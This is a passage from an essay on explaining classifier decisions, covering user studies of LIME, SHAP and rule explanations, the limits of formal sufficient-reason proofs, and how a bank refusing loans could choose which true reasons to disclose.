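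Perceptrons are not self-aligned unless P = NP, because a classifier and a detector together can require points to add up to an exact total, as two voting linear models can.

These are worst-case results, and they assume somebody has a detector. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that good detectors are hard to build and treat π as an approximation. A proof that relies on π covers only the inputs π accepts, so if π wrongly rejects a real applicant, the guarantee doesn't apply to her. The probabilistic claims from earlier sections avoid this sharp boundary by giving unlikely inputs little weight, but somebody has to choose the weights.

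### What people do with rules and weights

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* acknowledges that guaranteed explanations may be too large for a human decision maker to take in, and that computing the smallest ones is not a realistic solution. Three or four features, as in most entries in the table of sizes above, should be manageable, but several hundred pixels are not. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a 2018 study by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants found that longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied.

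A sufficient reason is a kind of rule, so it also matters whether people understand rules better than the weights that LIME and SHAP produce. The early evidence conflicts. In a study of 26 students by Ribeiro and colleagues, students predicted far more accurately with anchors than with LIME, though they attempted fewer predictions. In a 2020 study by Hase and Bansal, people predicted a model's output correctly 81.9% of the time with LIME, 75.8% with Anchors and 70.7% with no explanation. The margins of error were 7 to 9 points, so it is uncertain which of the two methods helped more.

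Those figures come from *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), which found that the best method depends on the question. The researchers asked one group of online workers whether raising a feature would raise the model's output. They asked another group whether the model's training data contained a particular error, in which the average age had replaced the true age of some high earners. Each condition had 20 people, who answered 15 test questions.

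| Explanation | Effect of raising a feature | Error in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 67.4% |
| Additive model | 45.7% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 48.6% | 40.7% |

SHAP's failure on the first question fits Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about predicting the effect of a change. Chen and colleagues also trained a program to answer the questions from the same explanations. Using LIME's explanations, it got 92.9% right on the first question after four training examples. Those explanations therefore usually contained enough information to answer the question, but many people couldn't extract it.

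The most recent comparison, *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), was larger, with 340 participants recruited online. They saw either a small decision tree, a list of linear weights, or a mixture of the two, explaining a neural network that judged wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Each participant predicted the network's output for 40 cases, with the explanation visible in some and hidden in others, then tried to flip the output in 40 more cases by changing one attribute. The table shows the clearest differences.

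| Task | Data | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the output, explanation hidden | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Flip the output | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Rules helped while people could look at them, but people remembered weights better. Rawshan and colleagues attribute the rules' success with mushrooms partly to less linear data and partly to a tree with two fewer leaves. There was no significant difference in how well people flipped the mushroom predictions. The study excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test, so ordinary applicants might do worse than these figures suggest.

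Both kinds of explanation were approximations that agreed with the network in 90% of the cases shown, so someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90%. People who could see the tree scored 78.7% on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine. They lost 10 points to the tree's errors and more to their own, 11.3 points on mushrooms and 15.2 on wine. A proof could have removed only the tree's errors.

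*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested whether correctness makes explanations more useful. Its 200 participants predicted the decisions of a simulated AI from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. The task used artificial time series so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who predicted accurately, rather than making everyone somewhat worse. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants scored well above chance. These explanations resembled feature attributions. None of the studies here gave people proven sufficient reasons, which might be easier or harder to use.

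A true explanation can also do harm if the model is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that rule-based explanations persuaded people to rely on predictions even when the predictions were incorrect. A proof that three symptoms are enough to produce the model's diagnosis is not evidence that the patient has the disease, but a doctor in a hurry might treat it as evidence.

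### Pixels, neurons and missing causes

A verifier can prove only statements about things the model represents. Someone who sees a network recognise a 9 may want to know whether it relied on the loop. A proof that 457 pixels suffice for the prediction doesn't answer this, because "loop" is not an input, and turning it into a condition on pixels would require a definition that nobody has. Likewise, a certified circuit can match the network on every input in a region without establishing what any neuron stands for.

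*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine. A model diagnoses a disease from features such as age and blood pressure, but the cause is smoking, which the data don't record. An explanation might then name the patient's age. A solver could even prove that her age suffices for the model's diagnosis, but she would still have the wrong idea of why she was ill.

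### When the bank chooses the reason

Bordt and colleagues are mainly concerned with conflicts of interest. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get, but a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the applicant can't use against it. Bordt and colleagues call the second situation adversarial, and argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP give the bank too much freedom. The bank chooses the explanation method and its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation.

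Experiments by Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom there is in choosing an explanation. On a credit dataset with 20 features, more than 100 different changes would each have reversed the decision for any given person. Fewer than half of the changes that reversed a boosted-tree model's decision also reversed a logistic regression's. On medical data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ a lot even where the predictions matched. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so an examiner can't object that the bank has given the wrong reason.

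A guarantee stops the bank from giving a false reason, but the bank can still choose among the true ones. Suppose it refuses everyone without an income and everyone who lives in the north of the city. An applicant with no income who lives in the north has two sufficient reasons, "no income" and "lives in the north". Each has a single feature, so both are smallest sufficient reasons. The bank can send her a proof of the first and leave out the second. If she then finds a job and reapplies, the bank will refuse her again because she still lives in the north.

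One response is to demand all the reasons. In this example, the only minimal contrastive reason is income and location together, and the duality between the two kinds of reason gives both sufficient reasons. Yu and colleagues show that this duality also holds when impossible inputs are excluded, so existing programs for listing reasons still work. But the list can contain many thousands of reasons, as it does for the model that requires any ten of 20 features, and Yu and colleagues listed at most 20 reasons per instance. A bank that had to disclose only the shortest reasons could still hide a discriminatory reason that involved more features.

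Bordt and colleagues would advise the examiner to ignore the bank's explanations, because anyone who can check them must be able to run the model, and can then test it directly for discrimination. This works well in the example above, where changing only the location of applicants with an income immediately exposes the rule. Proofs would still be useful, since a verifier could search for two applicants who differ only in location but get different decisions, or prove that no such pair exists. The examiner would then choose what to prove, rather than the bank.

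The other reply is that people can dispute a stated property. If the bank writes to one applicant that having no income is enough for refusal, and another applicant with no income was approved, the two can refute the claim by comparing letters. Bordt and colleagues mention that individuals might pool their decisions and explanations in this way. Two SHAP charts rarely contradict each other so plainly. An examiner who knew the reference data and the value function could recompute the scores, but that would not settle whether income was "the most important factor", because the chart doesn't define importance.

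People can also dispute which inputs a proof covers. If the bank excludes some kind of applicant as impossible, people can disprove this by finding one real applicant of that kind, but only if the bank has disclosed the exclusion.
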